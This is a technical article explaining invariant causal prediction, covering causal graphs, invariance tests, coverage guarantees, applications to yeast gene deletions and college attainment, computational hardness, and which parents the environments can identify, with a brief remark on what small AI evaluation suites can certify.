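# Identifying causes from a few environments, and what small evaluation suites can certify about a model

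## Causes, environments and invariance

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) is a statistical method for finding the direct causes of a variable. It uses data from several conditions, called environments, and looks for predictors whose relation to the variable stays the same in all of them. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed the method in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015), building on the older idea that a cause keeps working the same way when the environment changes, while a mere correlate often does not. Most of the difficulty comes from how many environments one has observed and how they differ.

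### The cow and the pasture

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives what has become the standard illustration, a thought experiment about an image classifier trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in the training pictures are in green pasture and most of the camels are in desert, so the classifier can reach a low error by recognizing the landscape rather than the animal, but it then fails on a cow on a sandy beach.

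Real systems have failed in this way. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. It labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but for a cow at the seaside its top five labels included water and beach and no animal. They then measured the effect with camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras fixed at one spot, so the background at each site hardly changes. A classifier trained on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest mislabelled 19.06% of new pictures from those sites and 41.04% of pictures from nine sites it had never seen. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the relative gap grew. The mix of species was similar at old and new sites, so it probably does not explain the higher error rate at new sites. These results come from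 a 2018 system and are weak evidence about current ones, but researchers still study the problem. The tests of *WildIng* (2026), a recognition model for wildlife images, pair pictures from the African savanna with pictures from the American Southwest.

With pictures from only one country, a learner has no way to tell that grass is the wrong clue. Suppose we add a second country, where 90% of the cows stand on grass instead of 80%. Suppose also that cows and camels are equally common and that a tenth of the camels stand on grass in both countries. Then among the pictures *without* grass, about 18% show a cow in the first country and 10% in the second. The link between background and animal has changed modestly, while the link between shape and animal presumably has not. A learner can detect this by comparing the two countries, but not if their pictures are shuffled together. Shuffling is common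 practice, and Arjovsky and colleagues object to it for this reason.

The second country helps only because its cows stand on grass at a different rate. If that rate had also been 80%, and the camels' rate had matched the first country's, grass would have looked like just as good a clue even after a million extra pictures.

### Structural causal models and interventions

Pixels make awkward variables for a causal diagram, so the theory starts from quantities that somebody has already measured and named. A structural causal model is a list of equations, one per variable, each of which gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term of its own:

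X_j := f_j(parents of X_j, U_j)  and  Y := f_Y(parents of Y, U_Y).

The sign ":=" means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so we cannot rearrange the equation as in algebra. We assume that the noise terms U are independent of one another, meaning that no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones. Models of this kind go back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*.

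The causal graph has an arrow from every variable on the right of an equation to the variable on its left, and we assume here that it has no loops. The target, Y, is the variable whose causes we want to find. Its *parents* are the variables with an arrow straight into it. Its *ancestors* are all the variables from which we can reach Y by following arrows, and its *descendants* are all those we can reach from Y. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017), the target is a country's fertility rate in a given year, and the nine candidate causes include infant mortality, income per head and the share of people living in towns. If income affected fertility only by lowering infant mortality, it would be an ancestor of fertility but not a parent.

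An intervention is an outside change to how a variable comes about. Peters and colleagues work with several kinds:

- One can fix a variable at a value. Its old equation disappears, and with it all the arrows into the variable.
- One can change its noise, for instance by doubling the random part. The arrows stay and the variable still responds to its causes, only more erratically.
- One can shift its mean by adding something to the noise term, again leaving the arrows alone.

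In each case the variable's descendants change too. The investigator need not know which variables the intervention changed directly, and often nobody does. Deleting one gene from a cell, for example, can alter the activity of others that the experimenter didn't mean to affect. When the second environment is another country, the targets are even less clear, because the change of country amounts to many interventions that nobody designed.

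The environment variable E records which environment each observation comes from. It is a label, such as "country 1" or "country 2", and we add it to the graph with an arrow to every variable that the environments disturb. Heinze-Deml and colleagues require that E be neither a parent nor a descendant of Y. In their fertility study, E is the continent. We can safely enough assume that fertility does not determine which continent a country lies on. The assumption that the continent affects fertility only through the nine measured variables is much less safe, because ideas about family size also spread regionally and are hard to measure. Heinze-Deml and colleagues themselves call their choice of E debatable.

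### Why the parents give a stable relation

Look again at the equation for Y, and hold its parents at some value x. Then Y = f_Y(x, U_Y), and the only thing left to vary is the noise U_Y. If no environment touches the function f_Y or the distribution of U_Y, and the noise stays independent of the parents, the distribution of Y at that x must come out the same everywhere:

P_e(Y | parents of Y = x) is the same for every environment e.

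The proof is trivial, as Bühlmann (2018) says in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*. One could object to its assumption that a system consists of separate mechanisms, so that one can change the equation for infant mortality without changing the equation for fertility. Economists have called this *autonomy* since Trygve Haavelmo's work in the 1940s, and in the later literature on causal graphs it is usually called *modularity*. Haavelmo already saw that causality implies invariance. According to Bühlmann, hardly anyone tried to infer causes from invariance until ICP, perhaps because establishing an invariance takes a lot of data.

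Interventions on the causal parents themselves are allowed. If infant mortality halves, fertility may well fall, but the fertility expected *at a given level* of infant mortality stays the same.

A small example shows how other predictors differ from parents. It adapts a chain that Arjovsky and colleagues use, X₁ → Y → X₂, with Y := X₁ + noise and X₂ := Y + noise. All variables have mean zero and normal distributions, and the noise of Y has variance 1 throughout. In environment A, X₁ and the noise of X₂ also have variance 1. In environment B both have variance 4. The best linear predictions of Y are then:

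| Predictors used | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ (the parent) | 1.00 X₁ | 1.00 X₁ |
| X₂ (the descendant) | 0.67 X₂ | 0.56 X₂ |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.50 X₁ + 0.50 X₂ | 0.80 X₁ + 0.20 X₂ |

Only the first row is stable. The last row gives the most accurate predictions within either environment, so ordinary regression would select it, but its predictions would be unreliable in a third environment where X₂ was even noisier.

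### Reading independence from a graph

We can predict from the graph, without computing anything, which rows of such a table will be stable. To do this, we use conditional independence. Variables A and C are independent given B if, for someone who already knows B, learning A does not change what to expect of C. Three small graphs cover nearly everything needed for these predictions.

In a **chain**, A → B → C, knowing the middle variable blocks the path between the other two. Suppose the continent affects infant mortality, and infant mortality affects fertility, with no other route between continent and fertility. Continent and fertility are then related across the world, but unrelated among countries with the same infant mortality.

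**Common cause, A ← B → C.** If income lowers infant mortality and also draws people into towns, then living in towns and infant mortality will be correlated even if neither affects the other. The correlation disappears among countries with equal income, because knowing B blocks the path here too.

In a **common effect**, A → B ← C, A and C both cause B, which statisticians call a collider on this path. Knowing B creates a dependence between A and C, even if they are otherwise independent. For example, either an animal or wind can set off a camera trap. Suppose animals and wind come and go independently. Among the moments when the camera fired, an animal is much more likely to have been there if there was no wind. Knowing something further downstream, such as the number of pictures on the memory card, also creates a dependence, but a weaker one.

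For larger graphs, one checks every path between two variables, whichever way its arrows point. A set of known variables blocks a path if it contains a middle variable that is not a collider on that path, or if the path has a collider that is not in the set and has no descendants in it. If every path is blocked, the two variables are d-separated, and the graph guarantees that they are independent given the set. Inferring from independence in the data that every path is blocked also requires assuming *faithfulness*, meaning that no two effects happen to cancel exactly.

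When we add E to the chain from the table, it has arrows to X₁ and X₂, because the environments disturbed both. Given X₁ alone, E and Y are independent because conditioning on X₁ blocks the path E → X₁ → Y, and the path E → X₂ ← Y is blocked unless we condition on the collider X₂. Adding X₂ to the predictors opens the second path, which is why the last row of the table changed.

But if environment B had changed only the variance of X₁, E would have no arrow to X₂, so conditioning on X₂ would not open a second path between E and Y. The best prediction of Y from both variables would then be 0.50 X₁ + 0.50 X₂ in both A and B. X₂ would have a stable relation with Y in this prediction, even though it is a descendant of Y and not a cause.

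### Invariance as a condition on sets

A set S of predictors is *invariant* if Y is independent of E given X_S, written

Y ⊥ E | X_S,

where X_S stands for the variables in S. Put differently, for someone who knows X_S, the name of the environment carries no further information about Y. S may be any set, including the empty one, which is invariant when the distribution of Y itself never changes. With a single environment E is a constant and every set is invariant, so the condition excludes nothing.

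The condition concerns the whole distribution of Y, not just its average. In the original version of the chain, Arjovsky and colleagues let the noise of Y vary too, with a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The coefficient on X₁ stays at 1, but the scatter around the prediction grows, so {X₁} is invariant on average but not in the full sense. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, notes that requiring only the average to be invariant is strictly weaker. Patel adds that, in practice, environments can be compared only at values of X_S that occur in all of them. For example, if no cow in the first country ever stood on a beach, its pictures can't be used to compare beach scenes across countries.

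### Infinite data and finite data

A search for causes can fail because the available environments don't determine the answer, or because they do but the sample is too small to find it. A feature of the causal graph is *identifiable* if knowing the exact distribution in each available environment would be enough to determine it uniquely. Estimating that feature from a finite sample is a separate problem.

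Two models with opposite causal directions can produce the same data in one environment. In the first model, X has variance 1 and Y := X + noise of variance 1. In the second, Y has variance 2 and X := Y/2 + noise of variance ½. With normal noise, both models produce the same joint distribution, so more data from that environment can't distinguish them. Suppose a second environment adds independent noise to X, raising its variance to 4. The slope of Y on X is still 1 under the first model but drops to ¼ under the second, so data from this environment can distinguish them.

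Estimating which sets are invariant from data is also difficult. Patel ran simulations with eight candidate variables and 1,000 observations, and every prediction of his theory about which sets are invariant held up. But two natural designs for the invariance test rejected truly invariant sets 49.3% and 100% of the time, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. The problem is partly theoretical. Heinze-Deml and colleagues note that without assumptions about the shape of the relations, no known useful test of conditional independence keeps its false alarm rate below the chosen level, even as the sample grows.

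In these definitions, Y can be a quantity such as fertility, but it can also be the behaviour of an AI model, for instance whether it follows an instruction to delete a file. The predictors are then features of the situation in which the model finds the instruction, and the environments are written test scenarios, which together form a suite. Unlike demographers, evaluators can decide what to vary. But they tend to have few scenarios, and a model may behave well in all of them because of a feature that happened to accompany the one they cared about, as pasture accompanies cows. Running the same scenarios a thousand more times improves the estimate but not identifiability, so what a small suite can certify about a model depends first of all on which features the evaluators varied.

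## How invariant causal prediction works

The parents of Y form an invariant set, but other sets can be invariant too, and the data don't show which one is the set of parents. ICP therefore tests every possible set of predictors and keeps only the variables that belong to all the sets that pass. Peters and colleagues worked out the details mainly for linear relations with normally distributed noise.

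### Testing a single set

For a given set S, the null hypothesis is that one equation holds in every environment:

Y = μ + γ · X_S + ε.

The intercept μ, the coefficients γ and the distribution of the noise ε must be the same in every environment, and ε must be independent of X_S. If so, an ordinary least-squares regression of Y on X_S would, with unlimited data, give the same coefficients and residual variance in each environment. In practice one tests these two consequences. They are weaker than the hypothesis itself because two noise distributions can have the same variance but different shapes, so a few sets that aren't invariant will pass even with unlimited data. However, testing only these consequences does not make the test reject invariant sets more often.

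Peters and colleagues propose two versions of the test. The first leaves out one environment, fits the regression to the data from all the others, and uses it to predict Y in the environment left out. If the errors are much larger than the fit implies, S fails the test. This is the Chow test, a standard way of comparing regressions since 1960. The procedure is repeated for each environment, and the significance level α is divided by the number of environments to account for the repetition.

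The second version is faster. It fits a single regression to all the data, then uses a t-test and an F-test to check whether the residuals in each environment have the same mean and variance as those in the other environments. This is approximate because it ignores the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients, but it extends easily to logistic and nonlinear regression.

The fast version can also accept a set that is not invariant, however much data there is. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) gives an example in which X₁ causes both Y and X₂, and X₂ has no effect on Y. The variance of X₁ is 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second, while the noise in X₂ has variance 4 and then 1. The slope of Y on X₂ is 0.2 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, so {X₂} is far from invariant. The fast test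 accepts it anyway, because a regression on the pooled data has a slope of 0.5 and its residuals have exactly the same distribution in both environments. The true set {X₁} also passes, and because the two sets have no variable in common, ICP returns nothing. The Chow test would reject {X₂}, because a regression fitted in either environment has squared errors twice as large in the other.

### From tests to an answer

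The whole procedure, for p candidate variables, is short:

1. Test every subset S of the candidates at level α, including the empty set.
2. Return Ŝ, the variables that belong to every set the test did not reject.
3. For each set that passed, compute ordinary confidence intervals for its coefficients from the pooled data, and count the coefficient of any variable outside the set as zero. The final interval for a variable covers all its intervals from all the sets that passed.

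Take the chain X₁ → Y → X₂ again, but let the environments differ only in the variance of X₁, which is 1 in A and 4 in B. The noise terms of Y and X₂ have variance 1 in both. With unlimited data the four possible sets give:

| Set | Slopes in A | Slopes in B | Residual variance in A | Residual variance in B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | none | none | 2 | 5 | fails |
| {X₁} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | passes |
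| {X₂} | 2/3 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 5/6 | fails |
| {X₁, X₂} | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | passes |

The only variable common to {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} is X₁, which is the right answer. ICP gets this answer without having to identify {X₁, X₂} as the wrong set. A passing set that contains all the parents and some extra variables does no harm to the output, but a passing set that omits a parent removes that parent from the answer.

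The confidence intervals are wide because they cover the estimates from both accepted sets. The estimated coefficient of X₁ is 1 with {X₁} and ½ with {X₁, X₂}, so even with a lot of data its interval runs from about ½ to 1. The interval for X₂ runs from 0 to about ½. A third environment that changed the noise of X₂ would eliminate {X₁, X₂} and leave a narrow interval around 1 for X₁. *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation* (Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues, 2016) works through a similar chain in which the second environment disturbs the descendant as well as the parent, and only the true set passes.

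With finite data, the slopes 2/3 and 5/6 are hard to tell apart. By a rough calculation, at α = 0.05 the fast test needs about 50 observations per environment for an 80% chance of rejecting the empty set, but about 1,200 to have the same chance of rejecting {X₂}. The Chow test needs about 200 for {X₂}. With fewer observations than the chosen test needs, {X₂} will often pass alongside {X₁}, and ICP will then return nothing.

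### The coverage guarantee

Write S* for the true set of parents. Suppose S* passes its own test. Then it is one of the sets that we intersect, so the intersection cannot contain anything outside it. ICP can therefore name a false cause only if the test wrongly rejects S*, and the probability of that is at most α:

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ P(the test does not reject S*) ≥ 1 − α.

ICP may run thousands of tests, which would normally require a correction for multiple testing, but this proof needs none because it depends only on the test of S*. If another set passes by mistake, the output can only shrink. If the test wrongly rejects another invariant set, the output may grow, but never beyond S* as long as S* itself has passed. For the confidence intervals, the guarantee is 1 − 2α rather than 1 − α because two errors are possible: the test may reject S*, or S* may pass but its interval may miss the true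 coefficients.

The proof assumes that S* is invariant, which fails if an environment acts directly on Y. It does not assume faithfulness or identifiability, and the investigator need not know which variables the environments disturb. The guarantee does not cover how many parents ICP will find, so a procedure that always returned the empty set would satisfy it. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) remark in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that ICP's output easily becomes empty when there are not enough interventions.

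In simulations, Peters and colleagues compared ICP with six other methods on 100 random linear systems, generating 1,000 data sets from each. ICP kept its rate of false causes at or below the guaranteed 5%, while every other method reached 40% or more in some of the systems. But ICP was the best method for recovering the exact set of parents in only 23 of the 100 systems. LiNGAM, which infers causal direction from noise that isn't normally distributed, was best in 54.

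### Adding environments

With a single environment, every set of variables is invariant, including the empty set, so no variable belongs to all of them and ICP identifies no causes. The same happens with two identical environments.

More environments can only help, at least with unlimited data. Any set that is invariant across five environments is also invariant across any three of them. So in going from three to five, the list of invariant sets can lose members but cannot gain any, and the variables common to the whole list stay the same or increase. If S(𝓔) stands for the output with unlimited data from a collection of environments 𝓔, then

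S(𝓔₁) ⊆ S(𝓔₂) ⊆ S* whenever 𝓔₁ is part of 𝓔₂.

In the example, S is empty with A alone and {X₁} with A and B, and it stays {X₁} as we add environments, provided none of them changes the equation for Y. In general, how fast S grows and whether it ever reaches S* depend on which variables the environments disturb. Meinshausen and colleagues say they do not know whether ICP finds every direct cause that the distributions determine, so an empty S doesn't prove the data were uninformative.

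With finite samples, adding an environment can also shrink the output. α is split among more environments, so a false set that was narrowly rejected before may now be accepted.

### Deleting genes from yeast

The best-known application uses measurements of gene activity in baker's yeast. The data cover 6,170 genes, measured in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and once in each of 1,479 strains from which biologists had deleted a single gene. Peters and colleagues took each gene in turn as the target and looked for other genes whose activity directly affects it. Many of the candidate causes were among the deleted genes, so the researchers could check a claim such as "gene 5954 affects gene 4710" by looking at the activity of gene 4710 in the strain without gene 5954.

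The deletion later used to check a predicted cause must be kept out of the data ICP uses to predict it. Peters and colleagues therefore divided the deletion strains into three blocks and judged each candidate cause using only the two blocks that did not contain its own deletion. They also left out any strain in which the target itself was missing, because that would be an intervention on Y. The two environments were ordinary yeast and all the remaining deletion strains together. For every target, a standard prediction algorithm first picked ten candidate genes, and ICP then tested sets of at most three of them. Peters and colleagues set α at 0.01, corrected for the number of deleted genes. They kept a result only if at least one set fitted the data reasonably well and ICP identified exactly one cause.

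Peters and colleagues counted a claim as correct if deleting the supposed cause pushed the target's activity into the most extreme 1% at either end of its range in ordinary yeast. About 9.2% of randomly chosen pairs meet this criterion. The deletions could test eight of ICP's claims, and six were correct. Competing methods rank pairs without a cutoff, so the researchers took the top eight from each. Only one or two of the eight were correct for each of two rankings based on estimated causal graphs and two based on plain correlation, which is no better than guessing.

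Six correct claims out of eight is much better than chance but worse than the guarantee, which allows at most about a 1% chance of even one false claim if all the assumptions hold. Peters and colleagues think the assumptions of linearity and no hidden causes probably fail in this data set, and a single noisy measurement may also have misclassified a correct pair. The results also depend on the settings. With a looser requirement on how well the best set must fit, only 9 of the fast test's 21 claims were correct. The check can't distinguish direct effects from indirect ones, so the successes show that ICP found influences, but not necessarily parents.

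Meinshausen and colleagues reanalyzed the same yeast data with a much stricter criterion. A deletion counted only if it pushed both the deleted gene and the target outside the range of all the other measurements, which happens for about 0.1% of pairs. They held out a fifth of the deletions at a time and ranked pairs by how often ICP selected them in random subsamples. All of the top four pairs and seven of the top twenty were correct, whereas random guessing would be expected to get 0.03 correct pairs in its first 25. This is strong evidence that the ranking contains causal information, but it isn't an independent replication because the measurements are the same. A database of known gene interactions also supported only four of the top twenty pairs, and only one of those four was among the seven correct ones.

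### Pooling and splitting

With only one measurement per deletion, there was little choice but to pool more than a thousand different deletions into one environment. This may waste information, since each deletion disturbs the cell in its own way, but the coverage guarantee still holds. If the distribution of Y given its parents is the same under every deletion, it is the same in any mixture of deletions, so S* still passes.

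Pooling costs identifiability. Suppose we add to the chain above a third environment, C, in which Var(X₁) is 2.5. With A, B and C separate, ICP finds X₁. Now pool equal amounts of data from A and B. The variance of X₁ in the pooled data is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, the same as in C. The variance of Y is 3.5 in both, and the slope of Y on X₂ is 7/9 in both. A test that looks only at slopes and variances will accept every set, including the empty one, and ICP will return nothing. (A test that compared whole distributions could still notice that a mixture of two normal distributions is not itself normal.)

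However, keeping environments separate leaves less data in each, so each test has less power. Meinshausen and colleagues add that pooling is more robust when interventions have unintended effects on many genes. One can also try several groupings and combine the results, but must then lower α to correct for the extra attempts. Peters and colleagues would normally not pool if every environment has enough observations by itself.

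Conversely, we can validly split one data set into artificial environments if the variable that decides the split is not a descendant of Y. Splitting at random is harmless but useless, because the parts all have the same distribution. Splitting on a descendant of Y can make the true set of causes fail the invariance test. For example, if we put the high values of X₂ in one group and the low values in the other, Y will differ between the groups even among cases with the same X₁.

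Peters and colleagues split data about 4,739 American high-school pupils into two environments, those who lived within 10 miles of a four-year college and those who didn't. The target was whether a pupil got a college degree. Of the 8,192 possible sets of predictors, 1,565 passed. Only two variables had 90% confidence intervals that excluded zero. The pupil's test score had a positive effect, and having a father without a college degree had a negative one. Both effects are plausible, though nobody can verify them here. The analysis also assumes that distance has no direct influence on who gets a degree. I find that hard to accept without more argument, since a pupil who can live at home pays less for college.

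### Getting more out of the same tests

Taking the intersection discards a lot of information. If the sets that pass are {X₁} and {X₂}, ICP returns the empty set, even though at least one of the two variables is very probably a parent. This happens easily when a parent is strongly correlated with another variable. Heinze-Deml and colleagues proposed reporting such groups as "defining sets", the smallest sets guaranteed to contain at least one parent if S* is among the sets that passed.

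Li and Goeman (2026), in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, give each variable its own p-value. The p-value for "X₁ is not a parent" is the largest p-value of any set that leaves X₁ out. In the A and B example, it is the larger of the p-values for the empty set and {X₂}. ICP outputs exactly the variables whose p-value is at most α, with no correction for the number of variables. No correction is needed because S* leaves out every variable that is not a parent, so none of them can have a p-value below that of S*. Any false discovery therefore requires S* itself to have a p-value of at most α, which is the same event that the coverage proof bounds.

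Researchers who can tolerate some false discoveries usually control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false causes among those reported. This gives them more power because it requires a milder correction for multiple testing. ICP has no such correction to relax, so it is hard to gain power this way. Li and Goeman therefore convert the p-values into e-values, non-negative numbers that average at most 1 when the hypothesis is true, so large values are evidence against it. With these they can sometimes report more variables than ICP does.

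Li and Goeman's other proposal needs no new assumptions and seems more useful. It gives a lower bound on the number of parents in any group of variables, and with probability at least 1 − α all these bounds are correct at once. The bounds work because S* is probably one of the sets that passed. If it is, a group contains at least as many parents as the smallest number of variables it shares with any of those sets. In a simulated example with ten variables, eight of them parents, and α = 0.2, ICP returned only variable 4. The lower bound for the group {1, 4, 6, 9} was three, which was the true number of parents in it. Li and Goeman call the example relatively extreme.

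When every set fails, Peters and colleagues return the empty set. Li and Goeman instead return all the variables, following the mathematical convention for an intersection of no sets. In an application the empty set is the safer choice, because S* is among the sets that failed, so either the test wrongly rejected it or the assumptions are wrong.

### The cost of searching all sets

Each new candidate variable doubles the number of sets to test, so ten candidates give 1,024 sets and thirty give over a billion. The search can stop early if the empty set passes, or if two sets with no variable in common pass, because the output is then certain to be empty. Stopping early therefore saves time only when the method identifies no causes.

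The yeast study avoided the problem by choosing ten candidates per target and testing sets of up to three, 176 sets in all. If the preliminary choice includes all the parents with probability at least 1 − α, the final answer is still correct with probability at least 1 − 2α. That condition may well not hold. Martinet, Strzalkowski and Engelhardt (2022), in *Variance Minimization in the Wasserstein Space for Invariant Causal Prediction*, warn that the preliminary step may discard direct causes and keep other variables instead.

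There is probably no algorithm that avoids the search in general. Gu and colleagues study a simplified problem with two environments, linear relations, and exactly known variances and covariances. The task is to decide whether any set of predictors has the same, non-zero regression coefficients in both environments. They prove that this is NP-hard, which means that an algorithm whose running time grew only as a power of the number of variables would also give fast solutions to a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. They prove this by translating logical formulas into pairs of covariance matrices, so that finding an invariant set amounts to finding values that make the formula true.

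The problem remains computationally hard when the data determine the answer uniquely, and also when every set that isn't invariant is far from invariant. A set of causes can therefore be identifiable but impractical to compute, even with unlimited data. This is a worst-case result, though, and real problems may be much easier.

Martinet and colleagues reduce the number of tests from 2^p to p. For each variable, they test whether any prediction that omits it is invariant. If none is, the variable is a parent. But each test requires optimizing over all predictions that omit the variable, so much of the difficulty is now in the tests themselves. Zhang and colleagues point out that this optimization can get stuck at a suboptimal solution. That could be a serious error, because missing the most invariant prediction makes the omitted variable look more necessary than it is.

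Their own method keeps one test per variable but makes the optimization easier to control. They score a set by adding up, over pairs of environments, the squared differences in its regression coefficients and in its residual variances. The score is zero exactly when both are the same in every environment. In the A and B example, with equal weight on the two parts, the empty set scores (5 − 2)² = 9, {X₂} scores (1/6)² + (1/6)² = 1/18, and the other two sets score 0. The best score is 1/18 without X₁ and 0 without X₂, so only X₁ is needed to reach zero. With real data, a resampling procedure determines how large the best score without a variable must be before that variable can be declared a parent.

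To find the best score without listing every set, Zhang and colleagues write the problem as a mixed-integer program, which has an on-off switch for each variable alongside the ordinary numerical unknowns. A solver first lets the switches take values between 0 and 1, which gives an easy problem whose solution is a lower bound on the scores of a whole family of sets. If that bound is no better than the best score found so far, the solver can discard the family. When the solver finishes, it has proved that no set scores better than the one it found. If it is stopped early, it gives a limit on how far the best score found can be from the optimum. Zhang and colleagues report that their tests find more true parents than ICP in simulations while keeping false discoveries under control. In the worst case the solver may still have to examine an exponential number of sets, which is consistent with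 the hardness result.

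## Which variables the environments can separate

Even with unlimited data, a test that never errs and enough time to try every set of predictors, many sets besides the true parents will usually pass. How many of the parents ICP can identify depends on which variables all the passing sets share, and therefore on which variables the environments disturb.

### The family of invariant sets

Once we know the parents of Y, a variable that is neither a parent nor a descendant adds no information about Y in any environment. Every set that contains all the parents and no descendants is therefore invariant, as Patel stresses. Suppose that three of the nine candidate causes of fertility are parents and the other six are neither parents nor descendants. We can add any selection of the six to the three parents, so at least 2⁶ = 64 sets are invariant. New environments can't reduce this number unless they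 interfere with fertility itself.

Other sets may pass too, and Patel states two conditions that limit which ones do. Under *parent activation*, every set missing a parent of Y fails invariance in the available environments. Under *descendant activation*, every set containing a descendant of Y fails. If both hold, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the parents and no descendants, so the parents are the unique smallest invariant set.

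This theorem nearly restates its two conditions, and Patel acknowledges that he does not derive them from anything weaker. Separating the conditions is still useful because one can hold without the other. In the running example X₁ → Y → X₂, environments A and B differ only in the variance of X₁. Both {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} pass, so parent activation holds and descendant activation fails, but the smallest invariant set is still the right one. Parent activation alone is enough to make the parents the smallest invariant set. ICP also finds all the parents if and only if parent activation holds, since a parent drops out of the intersection exactly when some invariant set omits it.

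*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) uses nearly the same two conditions and also requires that spurious predictors not exactly compensate for missing true ones.

### The two conditions in simulations

Patel's paper is a single-author preprint, and its evidence comes entirely from simulated systems. The main check of the theorem used eight systems, in each of which Y had three parents among eight candidate variables. There were five environments, one without interventions. The other four shifted the means of some variables and increased their noise, and they always disturbed Y's children, the variables that Y affects directly. With 1,000 observations or more, Patel's test rejected every set made up of only some of the parents, and every descendant on its own. It accepted 92% to 100% of the sets made up of all three parents and one non-descendant.

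To find the smallest invariant set, however, the test must both accept the parents and reject every smaller set. With 500 observations, it did this in three of the eight systems. With 1,000 it did so in six, and with 2,000 in seven.

The check also leaves out the hardest case, the parents plus a descendant. Descendant activation concerns every set that contains a descendant, but Patel tested descendants only one at a time. In a separate study with ten variables and 2,000 observations, the same test rejected the parents plus a descendant only 28% of the time. Once all the parents are included, a descendant explains little more, so the change in its role is hard to detect. The high acceptance rate for the parents plus a non-descendant is also less informative, because a test that seldom rejects any set containing the parents would produce the same rate. The proof doesn't depend on that result,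 though.

In the same study Patel explains why the two natural test designs so often rejected the true parents. One design, which rejected them about half the time, fits a single regression to all the data, groups observations with similar predicted values, and compares the errors across environments within each group. But observations with the same predicted value can have very different predictors, so the environments still differ within a group, and the test wrongly treats this as a change in how Y behaves. The other design, the generalised covariance measure, always rejected them. It has to estimate how likely each environment is given the predictors, and this estimate breaks down when strong interventions make the environment almost certain from the predictors. Yet strong interventions are also the ones that make non-invariant sets easy to recognize.

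Patel's preferred test groups observations by the predictors themselves. It wrongly rejected the parents 6% to 9% of the time, depending on the shape of the relation between Y and its parents. Its drawback is the 28% figure above. A version without the grouping rejected the parents plus a descendant 86% of the time, but it also wrongly rejected the parents up to 16% of the time when their effect levelled off at extreme values.

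Another experiment removed parent activation on purpose. It had 1,000 candidate variables and four parents. Patel scored each answer by the number of variables it shared with the true parents, divided by the number of variables in either set, so a perfect answer scores 1. He compared ICP's intersection with a rule that returns the smallest set to pass:

| Environments that disturb the parents | Intersection | Smallest passing set |
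|---|---|---|
| Every environment with interventions disturbs every parent | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Each parent is disturbed in one environment | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| None | 0.03 | 0.27 |

Each number is an average over only eight runs. As the disturbances disappeared, the intersection shrank towards the empty set, and it never averaged more than 0.12 false causes per run. The smallest-set rule returned 0.62 false causes per run even in the first row, although it looks better in the table. Wrongly accepting one small set is enough to make that rule return false causes, whereas the same mistake usually just shrinks the intersection.

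### Which parents ICP returns

Parent activation is a condition on sets, and checking it for each set would be tedious even with the causal graph in hand. Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022), in *Invariant Ancestry Search*, give a formula that reads ICP's output directly off the graph. It assumes that every relevant variable is measured, that faithfulness holds and that E has no arrow into Y. With unlimited data, ICP then returns

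PA(Y) ∩ ( CH(E) ∪ PA( AN(Y) ∩ CH(E) ) ).

PA stands for parents, AN for ancestors and CH for children, so CH(E) contains the variables that the environments disturb directly. ICP finds a parent of Y if and only if the environments directly disturb either that parent or one of its children that is also an ancestor of Y.

Every invariant set must contain each parent X of Y that the environment E disturbs directly. The path E → X → Y has no other variable on it, so only X can block it.

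Suppose the environments disturb K, an ancestor of Y that X affects, but not X itself. The disturbance affects Y through K, so an invariant set must contain K or something between K and Y. But K is a common effect of the environment E and X, so conditioning on K, or on anything downstream of it, makes E and X dependent. This opens the path E → K ← X → Y, which only conditioning on X can close. X therefore belongs to every invariant set, even though the environments don't disturb it.

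In the fertility example, suppose that one unit of income lowers infant mortality by one unit and directly lowers fertility by one unit, while one unit of infant mortality raises fertility by one unit. Income and all the noise terms have variance 1, except that on the second continent a disease raises the noise variance of infant mortality to 4. Infant mortality alone fails the test because the slope for predicting fertility from it is 1.5 on the first continent and 1.2 on the second, where the disease makes it a weaker signal of income. Income alone fails because the residual variance rises from 2 to 5. Only the two together pass, so ICP identifies both as parents of fertility even though the disease disturbed only infant mortality.

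For every remaining parent X, some invariant set omits X. To construct one, we take the other parents of Y and add X's parents, the children of X that are ancestors of Y, and the other parents of those children. Together these variables block every path from E to Y through X. The intersection of all invariant sets therefore omits X too.

The simplest case in which ICP fails is the chain E → A → X → Y. Suppose X equals A plus noise of variance 1, Y equals X plus noise of variance 1, and the variance of A is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. In both environments, regressing Y on A gives slope 1 and residual variance 2, and regressing Y on X gives slope 1 and residual variance 1. {A} and {X} therefore both pass, and because they have no variable in common, ICP returns the empty set. The formula gives the same answer, because the environments disturb only A, and X is not a parent of A.

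The environments in this example raise the variance of X, Y's only parent, from 2 to 5, but they don't change the equation that produces X. Patel suggests that parent activation holds, barring cancellation, if for each parent some environment shifts that parent's distribution given the other parents. The chain is a counterexample, because the distribution of X shifts and {A} still passes. In a third environment that doubled the noise variance of X, the residual variance of the prediction from A would be 3 instead of 2, so {A} would fail and ICP would return X.

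### Looking for ancestors instead

An empty answer seems wasteful in the chain, since both variables that passed affect Y. Mogensen and colleagues therefore propose *invariant ancestry search*, which returns every variable that belongs to at least one minimally invariant set, meaning an invariant set with no invariant proper subset. In the chain, the minimally invariant sets are {A} and {X}, so the search returns {A, X}.

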